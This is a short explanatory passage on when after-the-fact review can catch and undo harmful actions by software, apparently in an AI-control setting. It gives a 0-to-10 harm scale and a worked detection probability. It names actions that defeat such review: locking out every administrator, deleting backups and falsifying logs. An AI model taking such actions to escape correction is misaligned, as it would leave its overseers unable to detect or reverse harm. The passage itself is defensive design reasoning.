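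People can miss some kinds of harmful action and still repair the damage later. On Anthropic's harm scale of 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. If the software wrongly suspends an employee's account, and each daily review has an independent 50% chance of finding the mistake, reviewers have a 97% chance of finding it within five days. More reviews will not help if the reviewers keep misreading the same log entry, but the employee will probably report the problem.

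Detecting a harmful action later is enough only if the damage in the meantime is tolerable and someone can still reverse it. Locking out every administrator can leave no one able to do so, and deleting backups or falsifying logs can make other damage permanent. An organization that relies on undoing mistakes therefore has to treat actions like these as irreversible, even when each looks easy to reverse by itself.
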